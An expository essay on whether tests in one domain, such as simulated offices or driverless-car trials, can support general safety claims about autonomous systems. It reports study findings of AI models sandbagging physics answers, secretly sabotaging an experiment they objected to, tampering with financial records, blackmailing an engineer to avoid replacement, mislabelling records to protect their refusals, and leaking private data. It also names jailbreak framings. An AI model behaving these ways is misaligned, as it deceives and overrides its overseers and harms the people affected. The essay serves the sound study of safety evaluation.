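# Domain-specific testbeds as evidence for general claims about the safety of autonomous systems

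## What a testbed is, and the gap between a test and a general claim

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions to reach a goal, with little human direction. Driverless cars and AI agents are both examples. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments with limited human input. Most agents today combine a language model with a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of steps.

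People who build, buy or regulate autonomous systems usually judge how safe a system is by running it in a testbed, which is a simulated or real environment, and recording what happens. The target setting is the one they want to draw a conclusion about. It has its own tasks, stakes and oversight, meaning the people and procedures that can notice, stop or reverse a system's action.

A company might run driverless cars in one dry, flat city. The city's streets are the testbed, and the company logs collisions, hard braking and the moments when a human had to take over. The car also has an operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, speeds, tasks) in which its makers designed it to work. If the company wants to open a service in a second city with snow and trams, that city is the target setting. In a software example, researchers might invent a company, give it staff, files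 and a full inbox, and put a language-model agent in charge of the mail. They watch whether the agent forwards a confidential file or obeys an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a message. Because the company is fictional, the target setting is always somewhere else.

A general claim is a statement about a system's safety that extends beyond the settings in which it was tested. It can be as modest as "this failure could also happen elsewhere" or as broad as "the agent is safe". In safety engineering, the full written form of such a claim is a safety case, a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some generalization is unavoidable because, as Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting how it will perform in future, outside the evaluation. Official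 definitions of a testbed tend to omit this step. For example, five US senators introduced a bill on AI testing in May 2025 (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Looks to Improve AI Testing*), and its text defines a testbed by "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" (U.S. Senate, 2025), but a test can have all three qualities even if its setting differs from the one where the system will be used.

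### Why most tests stay in one domain

NITRD's *AI R&D Testbed Inventory*, the US government's catalogue of federally funded testbeds for AI research, has 40 entries that users can filter by domain of application. Testers have practical reasons for working in one domain at a time.

Building an environment takes a lot of work, because somebody has to write the inbox, the staff and the traps, and then check that a competent agent could complete the tasks. An alternative is to ask a model in a questionnaire what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) rejects this as a measure of how agents behave, but concedes that questionnaires are easier to set up, need much less computing and produce answers that are easy to grade. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, describes the need for realistic and reproducible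 testbeds as the bottleneck for safety work on deployments with many agents. Running a finished environment can take little time and computing by comparison, which gives a team that already has one a good reason to keep using it. For *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a simulated testbed for agents that act in physical space, researchers put four systems through 125 scenarios each in about six hours on a single graphics processor.

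Harm must also be measurable, so the grader needs to know what a correct outcome looks like. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) audited a benchmark of retail and airline tasks by comparing what agents left behind with a known correct end state. It could not repeat the audit on a second benchmark because that benchmark's software gave outsiders no way to construct the correct end state. Even where the comparison is possible, it can catch a wrong refund, which leaves a wrong number in a database, but not a tactless message to a grieving customer.

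Failures also have to be tolerable during testing. Car makers can start on closed tracks or with a human at the wheel, but hospitals have less room for error. Eric Shelley of Northwestern Medicine, a Chicago hospital group, told Becker's Hospital Review in *Health systems scale AI agents* that error tolerance in high-stakes clinical work is "essentially zero", and that his group's early successes with agents came in administration, documentation and coding, where it could accept some errors. So evidence accumulates in work where mistakes do little harm, rather than in the high-stakes work where people need it most.

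### A sample of the target, or a stand-in for it

Testers use testbeds in two ways that call for different arguments. A testbed can be a sample of the target setting, as when a firm that wants an agent to handle its mail tests the agent on a month of that mail. It can also stand in for a different setting. For example, researchers might use the fictional company to learn about a government ministry.

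Biologists use laboratory animals in the same two ways. Bolker (2009), in *Exemplary and Surrogate Models*, distinguishes a model that is an exemplar of a larger group, such as the zebrafish for vertebrates in developmental biology, from one that is a surrogate for a specific target, such as a rodent for a human patient. Bolker argues that the two roles require different criteria for choosing a model and support different conclusions. The parallel with testbeds is inexact but useful. When a testbed is a sample, the main worry is whether the tester drew the cases fairly, since a month of mail from the quiet season will mislead. When it is a stand-in, the tester has to argue that whatever would cause a failure in the target is also at work in the test.

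Athéa and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms*, add that a model is valid only for a given research question, not in general. They note that a living organism contains all the relevant variables, including unknown ones, whereas a computational model may omit an unknown but crucial variable. Similarly, a real street has cyclists doing things that no engineer thought of, while a fictional inbox holds only what its designers put there. Athéa and Heck also note that shared ancestry makes it plausible, but does not guarantee, that a finding in one species will hold in another. For example, a gene for an important synaptic protein also exists in a close relative of the animals, with its protein domains conserved, but there the protein sits in the cell nucleus and does an unrelated job. Running the same language model in an office and in a hospital likewise makes it plausible,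 but does not guarantee, that a finding in one setting will hold in the other.

When the real problem is dangerous or hard to grade, testers may replace it with a harmless or easily graded stand-in scenario. For some questions there may be no alternative. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They suggest that for the most dangerous of these properties, responsible researchers may never be able to run a test that closely resembles the real situation.

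### Three ways for a result to mislead

A test has internal validity to the degree that its scores have the cause readers assume. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where this failed from logs of agents' actions, including cybersecurity tests in which agents found the answers to their puzzles in online blogs. Test organisers can partly guard against this by keeping the test data hidden, as the US standards institute NIST does in a new sequestered testbed (NIST, 2026).

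Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) describes a failure in which a test for harmful stereotypes counted innocuous word pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

External validity is how well a result holds outside the test conditions. Small classes improved reading scores in well-run randomised trials in Tennessee, but when California cut its class sizes almost in half, scores improved little.

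Usage of these terms varies. Weidinger and colleagues say a test fails on internal validity if it captures only part of its subject, and Burden treats external validity as part of construct validity. The definitions above keep the three apart because problems with each need different remedies. Hiding the answers, for example, does not fix a test that measures the wrong property.

The California story comes from *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, in which the philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses it to distinguish "it works somewhere" from "it will work for us". On the usual account, California needed twice as many teachers and classrooms within a year, and the ones it got were worse, which cancelled the benefit of small classes. Cartwright thinks "external validity" is the wrong name for the problem, because a measured effect is almost never the same in a new setting. A stable tendency can carry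 over, meaning a contribution that a cause keeps making even when something else outweighs it, just as gravity still pulls on a pin that a magnet is lifting. On this view, an office test helps a hospital only if it reveals some tendency of the agent, such as asking before it does anything irreversible, and the hospital knows what else will influence the agent there. This account clarifies the task, but Cartwright admits that nobody has a good general method for establishing tendencies.

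Researchers can measure one part of the problem by running several systems in several settings and calculating the generalizability coefficient. This is the share of variation in observed scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between systems. Few safety studies do much of this, and Uuk and colleagues found high external validity in none of the 19 studies they examined. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautiously concludes that a single study is informative about one specific configuration. The audit of retail and airline tasks is a good example of this caution, since it explicitly makes its findings conditional on the 30 retail and 50 airline tasks.

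### One agent, from the office to the hospital

Suppose a software firm tests an agent on 1,000 tasks in a simulated office. The agent answers mail, books meetings and pays invoices, and graders find no harmful action in any of the logs. A hospital then proposes to let the agent order medicines, blood tests and scans.

Even if the office and the hospital were identical, the clean record would leave some room for failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 clean trials to rule out a harm rate of 1% while keeping the chance of wrongly passing the system below 5%. The same formula, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, gives a rate *p* of about 0.3% for *n* = 1,000. An agent that does harm in 3 of every 1,000 tasks would therefore still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 1,000 office tasks without harm. At that rate,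 a hospital that places 2,000 orders a day would have about six harmful orders daily.

A testbed can differ from deployment in its tasks, stakes and oversight, and the system may behave differently when tested. Any of these differences can invalidate an inference from one setting to the other.

The tasks are the most visible of these. Processing invoices never requires the agent to adjust a quantity to a patient's weight or kidney function. If the hospital's work were only a different mix of the same situations, the firm could use reweighting, recomputing the failure rate with the hospital's mix in place of the testbed's. But reweighting needs a measured failure rate for each kind of situation, and the office test provides none for dosing. The hospital also can't assume that an agent that handled hard office tasks will manage easy clinical ones. Burden asks what to make of a chess computer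 that beats the world champion and loses to an amateur; people's sense of what is difficult may be a poor guide to where a machine fails. The test's relevance also depends on which hospital work the agent would do. According to Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, health companies are applying general agents to referrals and to prior authorisations, the requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. This is office work within health care, so the 1,000 tasks provide much better evidence about it than about prescribing.

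The agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Kirgis and colleagues cite a log in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that evaluators would penalise it for doing too well on physics questions and that it should answer wrongly on purpose. An agent that took the invented office for a test could reason similarly and behave better there than it would in a real office. Kaur shows why a larger test would not help much in that case. If the agent adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, all 1,000 results depend on that one choice, and together they can carry no more information than the choice does.

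How often this happens is uncertain. Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence leaned against situational awareness, a broader property that includes a model's knowledge of itself. But they covered systems only up to mid-2025, and this verdict was the most sensitive to how they scored the studies. Behaviour can also change when the hospital connects the model to different software. Kirgis and colleagues report that small changes to prompts, scaffolds or computing budgets can flip a benchmark result.

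The stakes also differ between the office and the hospital. Weidinger and colleagues base their framework on the principle that context determines whether a capability causes harm. In the office, the agent may sometimes have sent the same reminder twice without the graders counting it as harmful. In the hospital, the equivalent mistake is a double dose. Higher stakes therefore make each failure worse and also change what counts as a failure. The result "no harmful action in 1,000 tasks" was counted under office rules, so the hospital would have to regrade the logs by its own standard before it could use even the raw number.

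Oversight can help or hurt the case for an agent's safety. A pharmacist who checks every order may catch errors that would otherwise have left the office. A pilot scheme in Utah shows how much a safety record can depend on the people who check the system's work. Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has handled renewals of existing prescriptions there. In the first phase, a physician reviews every recommendation, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. When the system recommended renewal, the physicians agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. Those requests don't necessarily mean the system made an error, but the patient benefits from the physician's review during this phase either way.

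That arrangement is temporary. *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, in the Dutch trade magazine ICT&health, reports that physicians must approve the first 250 decisions in each category of medicine, after which the system may proceed alone, with spot checks. Unless the system has improved by then, most of the cases in which a physician would have asked for a laboratory result will go through without one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that Utah had widened the experiment to several companies. The hospital in the invented case should likewise ask the software firm whether an employee approved each of the agent's messages before it left the simulated office. If so, the clean record reflects the work of both the agent and the employee, and the hospital is proposing to use the agent without the employee.

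## Stating the claim: what one domain can and cannot show

After its 1,000 clean office tasks, the software firm could tell the hospital several different things about its agent, and each would need different evidence:

1. An existence claim: the agent can fail in a particular way, such as forwarding a confidential file.
2. A comparison: the agent is safer than a rival's agent.
3. A rate claim: the agent does harm in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 tasks.
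4. A causal claim: a particular feature, such as an instruction hidden in an email, makes the agent fail.
5. A universal claim: the agent is safe in every setting where people might use it.

Tests in one domain can prove an existence claim, and they can refute a universal claim but not prove one. A tester can establish comparisons, rates and causes within the testbed, but needs further evidence before applying them elsewhere.

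### One failure against a thousand clean runs

One well-documented case is enough to support an existence claim. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) report eleven such cases in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave six language-model agents email accounts, file storage, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to break them. In one case, a researcher with no authority over an agent asked it for the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, and the agent refused. When the researcher asked for the full email instead, the agent sent it with the Social Security number, bank account and medical details unredacted.

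Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate failure rates. They reason that one concrete counterexample is enough to show a vulnerability, while showing robustness takes extensive evidence. For example, a single leak disproves the claim "this agent never gives private data to strangers", but a thousand conversations without a leak do not prove it, because the claim covers every conversation the agent could have, including ones unlike any of the thousand.

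Kaur states the second half of this asymmetry mathematically. Let *Q* be the mix of situations in the test and *P* the mix in deployment, and let *h* equal 1 in a situation where the agent does harm and 0 elsewhere. A clean test puts an upper limit on the average of *h* under *Q* but not under *P*, because all the harm may lie in a region *A* that is very rare in the test and makes up nearly all of deployment. For the office agent, *A* could be medicine orders, which the test never included.

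A counterexample also has limits, since it counts only against a claim that covers it. If a company says its driverless car is safe on dry city streets, a skid on snow doesn't refute that. How far a counterexample generalizes also depends on how the tester set up the system. Ash, another agent in the two-week study, agreed to keep a stranger's secret. It had no tool for deleting a single email, and it wiped its own email set-up to get rid of the message, which remained in the mailbox on the provider's website. An agent with a delete tool might never do this, so the case is only weak evidence that the same accident would happen at a firm whose agents have one. The Social Security number leaked under more ordinary conditions, which could be found at most companies: a mailbox containing private data and a stranger who asked indirectly.

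A single failure also does not refute the claim that failures are rare. Kaur considers a test of 520 independent prompts used to decide between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%. If we convert the results to odds, a clean run favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. A run with one harmful output also favours it, by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would produce about five harmful outputs on average. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run barely favours the lower rate (1.3 to 1), and one harmful output favours the higher rate (1.5 to 1). One failure therefore refutes the claim that failures never happen, but whether it is evidence against the claim that they are rare depends on how rare the claim says they are.

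### Comparisons and rates

To say that one system is safer than another, a tester has to test both in the same situations with the same surrounding software. *Agents of Chaos* can't support a comparison between the two language models it used, because the agents running on each model were on separate servers and the researchers put them in different situations.

Using the same scenario for every model solves only part of this problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen or so models in several simulated workplaces, with 20 runs per model in each. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment and learns that its managers have decided to go ahead anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked or altered the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it concealed this from the team. xAI's Grok 4.3 interfered in 3 of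 20. In another scenario, the founder of a failing start-up asks an agent to tidy away records that show a $35,000 payment to himself. Grok 4.3 tampered with the records in 19 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6. A tester who had run only the laboratory scenario would have judged Grok the safer of the two models, the opposite of what the fraud scenario suggests.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these results. They write that twenty runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but too few to rank the models by how often it occurs. They also looked for failures deliberately, and adjusted the scenarios while testing them on a few particular models. A low score may therefore only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that makes that model fail. A comparison meant to hold beyond one setting needs several scenarios, none of them tuned to one of the systems.

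A claim about a failure rate is also limited to the scenario tested. For 11 concealed interventions in 20 runs, the standard 95% interval is about 34% to 74%. More runs would narrow the interval, but only around the rate for this one scenario. The number of failures in deployment depends on how often a situation arises and how often the agent fails in it. Stress tests like these estimate only how often the agent fails, in a situation that the testers kept because the agent failed in it. They provide no information on how often an AI laboratory overrules an agent's moral objections.

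Kaur goes further and denies that a harm rate is a property of a model at all. The figure also depends on how the tester tries to provoke harm, defines it and draws the sample. It matters, too, whether the tester counts prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were harmful. Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment should rest on the per-response rate, which readers cannot calculate from the published figures.

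### Causes

To show that something causes a failure, a tester changes only that thing and holds everything else fixed. Lynch and colleagues tested models that judge the work of other models, a common arrangement in AI training, in this way. Each judge read a record in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label the model "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the judge that developers would use "non-compliant" records to train such refusals out of future models. In a second version, they told it that developers would use "compliant" records for this instead, and in a third they didn't mention a consequence.

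Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls when the correct label would train away the refusals. The figure fell to 16.7% when the consequence was reversed, and was 27.8% when no consequence was stated. The records and the correct answer were the same each time, so the sentence about training must have caused most of the wrong labels in the first version. This is strong evidence for a causal claim, but it comes from a single, rather artificial domain.

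The same data are poor evidence for comparing companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the wrong label in only 11.1% of calls under the first version. But all the refusals concerned the welfare of AI systems or mass surveillance, which Claude models often treat as moral matters, and the researchers had not searched as hard for subjects that might sway other companies' models. This selection weakens the causal claim less, because testing that claim involves comparing each model only with itself.

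Nobody should expect the effect to be the same size at a different company, because it changed so much when the researchers edited the judges' instructions. Under a stricter definition of "non-compliant", wrong labels from Mythos Preview fell from 85.6% to 6.7%. In most of the remaining calls it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to choose. A tendency in Cartwright's sense may still carry over, in which the model's judgement shifts towards the outcome it favours unless something else prevents it. Before relying on that tendency elsewhere, a reader would want to know whether the judge in the new setting can infer what its labels are for, and whether its instructions leave it room to reinterpret the question.

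### Safety across settings

A universal claim mostly covers settings where nobody has run a test. Kaur gives three minimum conditions for any inference from a safety test to deployment.

*Statistical sufficiency* means the test has enough trials to tell a real difference in safety from noise. The number needed depends on how rare the harm is, and a later section gives the calculation.

*Distributional validity* means that the situations in the test represent those in deployment. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. On one measure of textual similarity, where higher means more alike, the test prompts averaged 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real questions. A second measure gave nearly the same gap. The two collections therefore don't represent ordinary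 use. They were designed to represent deliberate attacks, but how well they do so is unknown because no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

*Structural generalization* means that the system passed because it has a lasting disposition to avoid harm, not because it has learned to recognise certain test items. Attackers have bypassed language models' refusals by putting a forbidden request in the past tense, translating it into another language or framing it as role-play. A model that refuses only the familiar wording can pass the test without having this disposition.

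Tests in a single domain can satisfy the condition on sample size, given enough trials, but they can satisfy the condition on representativeness only for that domain and very similar settings. Testers can probe for a lasting disposition by rewording the tasks, but in a simulated office this still only tests the system on office tasks.

A further assumption concerns the scaffold, the software around the model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues that inferring broad safety from a model's answers to questions means assuming both that the answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold and that its behaviour generalizes across real-world situations. The paper's two authors think any assessment of a property as broad as safety needs something close to both assumptions. They consider the step from bare model to scaffold a strong assumption without much support,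 though they concede that the question is still open. For the hospital, even a perfect match between office and clinical tasks would therefore not be enough if its own software gives the model different information or powers.

### The blackmail study

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) is probably the best-known attempt to learn about AI agents from a fictional company, and people have drawn claims of all five kinds from it. Researchers stress-tested language models in simulated corporate environments. Willison's blog note, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, puts the number of models at 16. According to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025), leading models under enough pressure chose harmful actions to achieve their goals or to keep themselves in operation.

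The scenario that made the news had first appeared in the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic's report on its safety tests of that model. The model had access to emails that implied that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. Other scenarios in the study involved corporate espionage and murder.

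The researchers who ran the study acknowledge in their supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp*. According to Uuk and colleagues, the researchers also cautioned that such an artificial setting might lead them to underestimate how common the behaviour is in the real world. These limits could bias the results in opposite directions. A story with only one way out should make blackmail more frequent than in an ordinary office, while a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The study cannot show which effect is larger.

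| Claim | What the blackmail scenario supports | What a claim about real workplaces also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Good evidence that models can resort to blackmail when they act as agents | Reason to think that the same ingredients can come together in a real company |
| Comparison | Evidence that the problem is not confined to one developer's models; differences between models describe these scenarios only | More scenarios, which nobody has tuned to particular models |
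| Rate | How often a model attempts blackmail in this story | How often real work produces such a situation |
| Cause | A suggestion that the threat of replacement sets off self-preserving behaviour | Scenarios in which the model also has a harmless way to protect its goal |
| Universal | A refutation of "these models never blackmail anyone" | For a claim of safety, evidence from many other settings |

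The causal row is the most open to dispute. Uuk and colleagues note that the models sometimes reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own survival, and that the scenario made harm the only option that preserved the goal. A model that was only trying to solve the problem it was given might have produced the same email.

The existence claim applies to the models the researchers tested. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests, so the result may not hold for its newer models.

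### The charge of contrived anecdote

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise a line of research, including the blackmail study, that asks whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers collected such feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange.

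Summerfield and colleagues find that research on scheming similarly relies on anecdote, lacks control conditions and has no agreed account of what would count as evidence. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a human worker and deceived him into solving a CAPTCHA. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and also browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. They say the blackmail scenario shows that models can generate unethical behaviour, but reveals little about their propensity to do so or how common the behaviour would be in a less contrived situation.

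The reply to this charge is that an existence claim needs no representative sample. A stress test is meant to disprove a statement such as "the model always acts as its developer intends", and one violation is enough, however odd the circumstances. On this view, how much a study needs control conditions depends on what it claims. They are essential to a claim that a model *tends* to misbehave, because the right instructions can make a model display almost any tendency. For the weaker claim that a model is *capable* of an elaborate deception, one example may be enough if it is too elaborate to be accidental.

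Much of the criticism still holds after this reply, but it applies to the readers who turned "models can do this" into "models do this". The two sides disagree about what the behavior is an example of. Nim did make signs, and the rival explanations concerned whether they were language. Similarly, the logs clearly show that a model wrote a blackmail email, and an engineer who received a real one would be harmed whatever had produced it. That is enough for many decisions about which powers to give an agent. But "the model schemes to preserve itself" is a claim about why the model wrote the email, and no number of logs can establish it without a comparison that rules out more ordinary explanations.

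### Grading the evidence for loss of control

In their review, Uuk and colleagues apply this sort of scrutiny to the broader fear of loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system's behavior. The 19 studies they reviewed tested for eight properties that theorists think could contribute to such a loss. Some studies covered several properties, for 25 study-property pairs in total.

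Three of the reviewers independently rated each pairing on construct validity, external validity and content validity, which is how fully a test covers the property. They rated each as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the property counted as "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study had found against it. If most were "reasonable", "highly" replaced "weakly". The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

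Six of the eight properties were weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was speculative because its two studies had conflicting findings, and situational awareness was weakly implausible. External validity was the most uniform weakness, with 24 cautionary ratings and one "insufficient". The same blackmail experiment appears three times. Its construct validity was rated "reasonable" as evidence of agency, the ability to plan and act autonomously, but it received only cautionary ratings as evidence of self-preservation or strategic deception. A reader can see directly in the logs that a model made a plan and carried it out, but has to infer that it did so in order to survive.

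The reviewers acknowledge most of the weaknesses in their method. They favoured influential studies, which probably means striking ones, and nobody has validated their rules for combining the ratings. Those rules also give a positive finding from an artificial test the same label, "speculative", as a study that found nothing. The reviewers worked out that under a stricter rater, only strategic deception would have remained weakly plausible. A more generous rater would have raised both strategic deception and agency to highly plausible.

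Uuk and colleagues attribute the low grades to flaws in the tests rather than to a failure to find dangerous behaviour, so "weakly plausible" should not be read as mild reassurance. The main exception is situational awareness, where the best-designed study in the review looked for it and found little.

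## Choosing the domain, and using a harmless problem as a stand-in

After settling on a claim, a tester needs a domain with harms that can be counted, failures that people can tolerate during the test, and a record of how people do on the same work. Without this human baseline, a harm rate is hard to interpret. A rate of 1% is alarming if staff cause the same harm once in 10,000 tasks, but encouraging if they cause it once in 20. The logs should be complete, since a log of only the agent's final message won't show which confidential files the agent opened. Most importantly, the domain should share the features of the target setting that cause failures. For example, if failures come from orders that depend on a patient's weight, a simulated hospital without such orders adds little evidence, even if its ward names are realistic.

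The table compares six common domains on these properties. One of them, the cyber range, is an isolated computer network for practising attack and defence. The ratings are rough judgements, and the design of a particular test could change any of them.

| Domain | Measurable harm | Human baseline | Complete logs | Tolerable failures | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Good: collisions and injuries | Good: people drive the same roads | Good: sensors and controls | Good on a closed track, poor on public roads | Driving elsewhere, and other machines that move among people |
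| Software work | Mixed: tests catch broken code but can miss a security hole | Good: professionals can attempt the same tasks | Good: every command and file change | Good in an isolated copy | Other computer work with clear instructions |
| Cyber ranges | Good: the agent reaches a protected machine or it doesn't | Fair: few people have the skills | Good: commands and network traffic | Good while the isolation holds | Real networks with similar machines and defenders |
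| Customer service | Mixed: a wrong refund is visible, a tactless reply is not | Fair: firms have records of their staff but seldom publish them | Good: messages and database changes | Fair: many mistakes can be put right with money | Other work governed by written rules |
| Office e-mail | Mixed: a leaked file is easy to spot, poor judgement is not | Poor: firms rarely count the same mistakes by staff | Good in an invented company, partial in a real one | Good in an invented company, poor in a real one | Many jobs that combine private data with messages from strangers |
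| Household robots | Mixed: breakages are obvious, near misses need an observer | Good: people can do the same chores | Fair: cameras miss some contact | Good with crockery, poor near children | Other homes, which vary a great deal |

Failures usually do more harm in a test that more closely resembles the target. The software firm could make its office test more realistic by giving the agent real mail, but then any leak would be real too. Car makers reduce this problem by testing in stages, though results from the stage with a human at the wheel reflect the combined performance of the car and the human.

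Easy grading has a less obvious drawback. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) explains that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can readily train models on similar tasks. The same may happen with safety. If a program can detect leaked files, a developer can train an agent until it stops leaking files in tests, and the remaining harms will be those the program cannot detect. Some evidence suggests that automatic scoring overstates ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

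The claim determines which property a tester can give up. An existence claim requires good logs and a domain where failures do no damage, but the domain does not have to resemble the target. For a rate claim about a particular firm, the domain must resemble that firm, even if this makes grading slow and expensive. A claim that the agent is safer than an employee requires a human baseline.

### Driving as a guide to other AI

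Missy Cummings, an engineer who served as senior safety adviser at the US highway safety agency NHTSA, argues that self-driving cars show what to expect from AI in general. She drew five conclusions in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023):

1. Human error moves from the driver to the programmers. Cummings lists four crashes between October 2021 and March 2023 that she blames on faulty software, including a driverless car that hit a sign and a lorry that hit a concrete barrier.
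2. AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. Cars from many makers sometimes brake hard for no apparent reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about this "phantom braking" in two Tesla models.
3. Estimating probabilities does not amount to judgement under uncertainty. A robotaxi run by the company Cruise was turning left when it guessed that an oncoming car would turn too, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The robotaxi stopped in the middle of the junction, and the other car hit it.
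4. AI needs maintenance. Another Cruise car ran into an articulated bus because its model had guessed the position of the rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses could have the same trouble.
5. AI affects the larger system around it. Self-driving cars stop when they can't resolve their uncertainty, and stopped cars block streets. Twenty Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote-operations centre caused a massive traffic jam.

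Cummings generalizes from cars to other AI by pointing to a shared mechanism. She says a language model guesses the next word and a car guesses the next steering input, both from patterns in their training data, and neither understands the situation. A car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, perhaps because of the angle of the sun, and a chatbot can answer differently when a user reorders the words in a prompt.

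Cummings's points about maintenance and wider effects barely depend on this mechanism, because any system can go out of date when conditions change after its training, and any widely used system that stops without warning can hold up the people who rely on it. But her point about judgement depends on it almost entirely. She wrote in 2023 that language models could not cope with a lack of information, and we cannot tell from car crashes of that period whether this is true of much newer models doing other kinds of work.

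One objection to the analogy is that driving has a much narrower goal than open-ended work. A car has to reach an address without hitting anything or breaking traffic law. An office agent may receive a new goal with every message, and two managers may disagree about whether it did the right thing. Failures are also easier to identify in driving. METR notes that self-driving already has a valid measure of performance, the mean time between failures, and it used an entirely different method for its driving data than for other domains.

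This objection weakens reassuring inferences more than it weakens warnings. If engineers did not foresee phantom braking in a domain with one narrow goal, they should expect surprises in work with many goals. But a fleet's good safety record is poor evidence that an office agent will keep a secret, even if the fleet crashes less often than human drivers. Some warnings don't transfer either, since low sun can confuse a car's camera but doesn't affect an agent that reads text.

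### A trend may carry over where a level does not

METR's cross-domain comparison shows how much the 50% time horizon can vary between domains for the same generation of AI. This horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For an agent with horizon *h*, the odds of failure on a task of length *t* are e<sup>*β* log₂(*t*/*h*)</sup>. In METR's own set of software and research tasks, *β* averages roughly 0.6, so each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

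METR had first measured horizons only on that set. To check whether the results were specific to software, it used published scores from nine existing benchmarks, covering tasks such as answering science questions, solving contest math problems, programming, and operating websites and desktop software. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR assumed that *β* was 0.6 and solved for the horizon that would produce that score. This can cause large errors, and METR advises treating the result for any single benchmark as noisy.

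In early 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and mathematics, doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Applying METR's software figure of about 100 minutes to computer use would have greatly overstated the horizon, which this comparison implies was between one and two and a half minutes. Applying the software growth rate would have been roughly right.

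A single weakness may account for much of such a gap. OSWorld, the paper that introduced the desktop benchmark, found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. An agent that knew what to do but missed the button scored no better than one that did not know what to do. METR doubts that inaccurate clicking also explains the low scores on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks in which agents can read the page's underlying structure.

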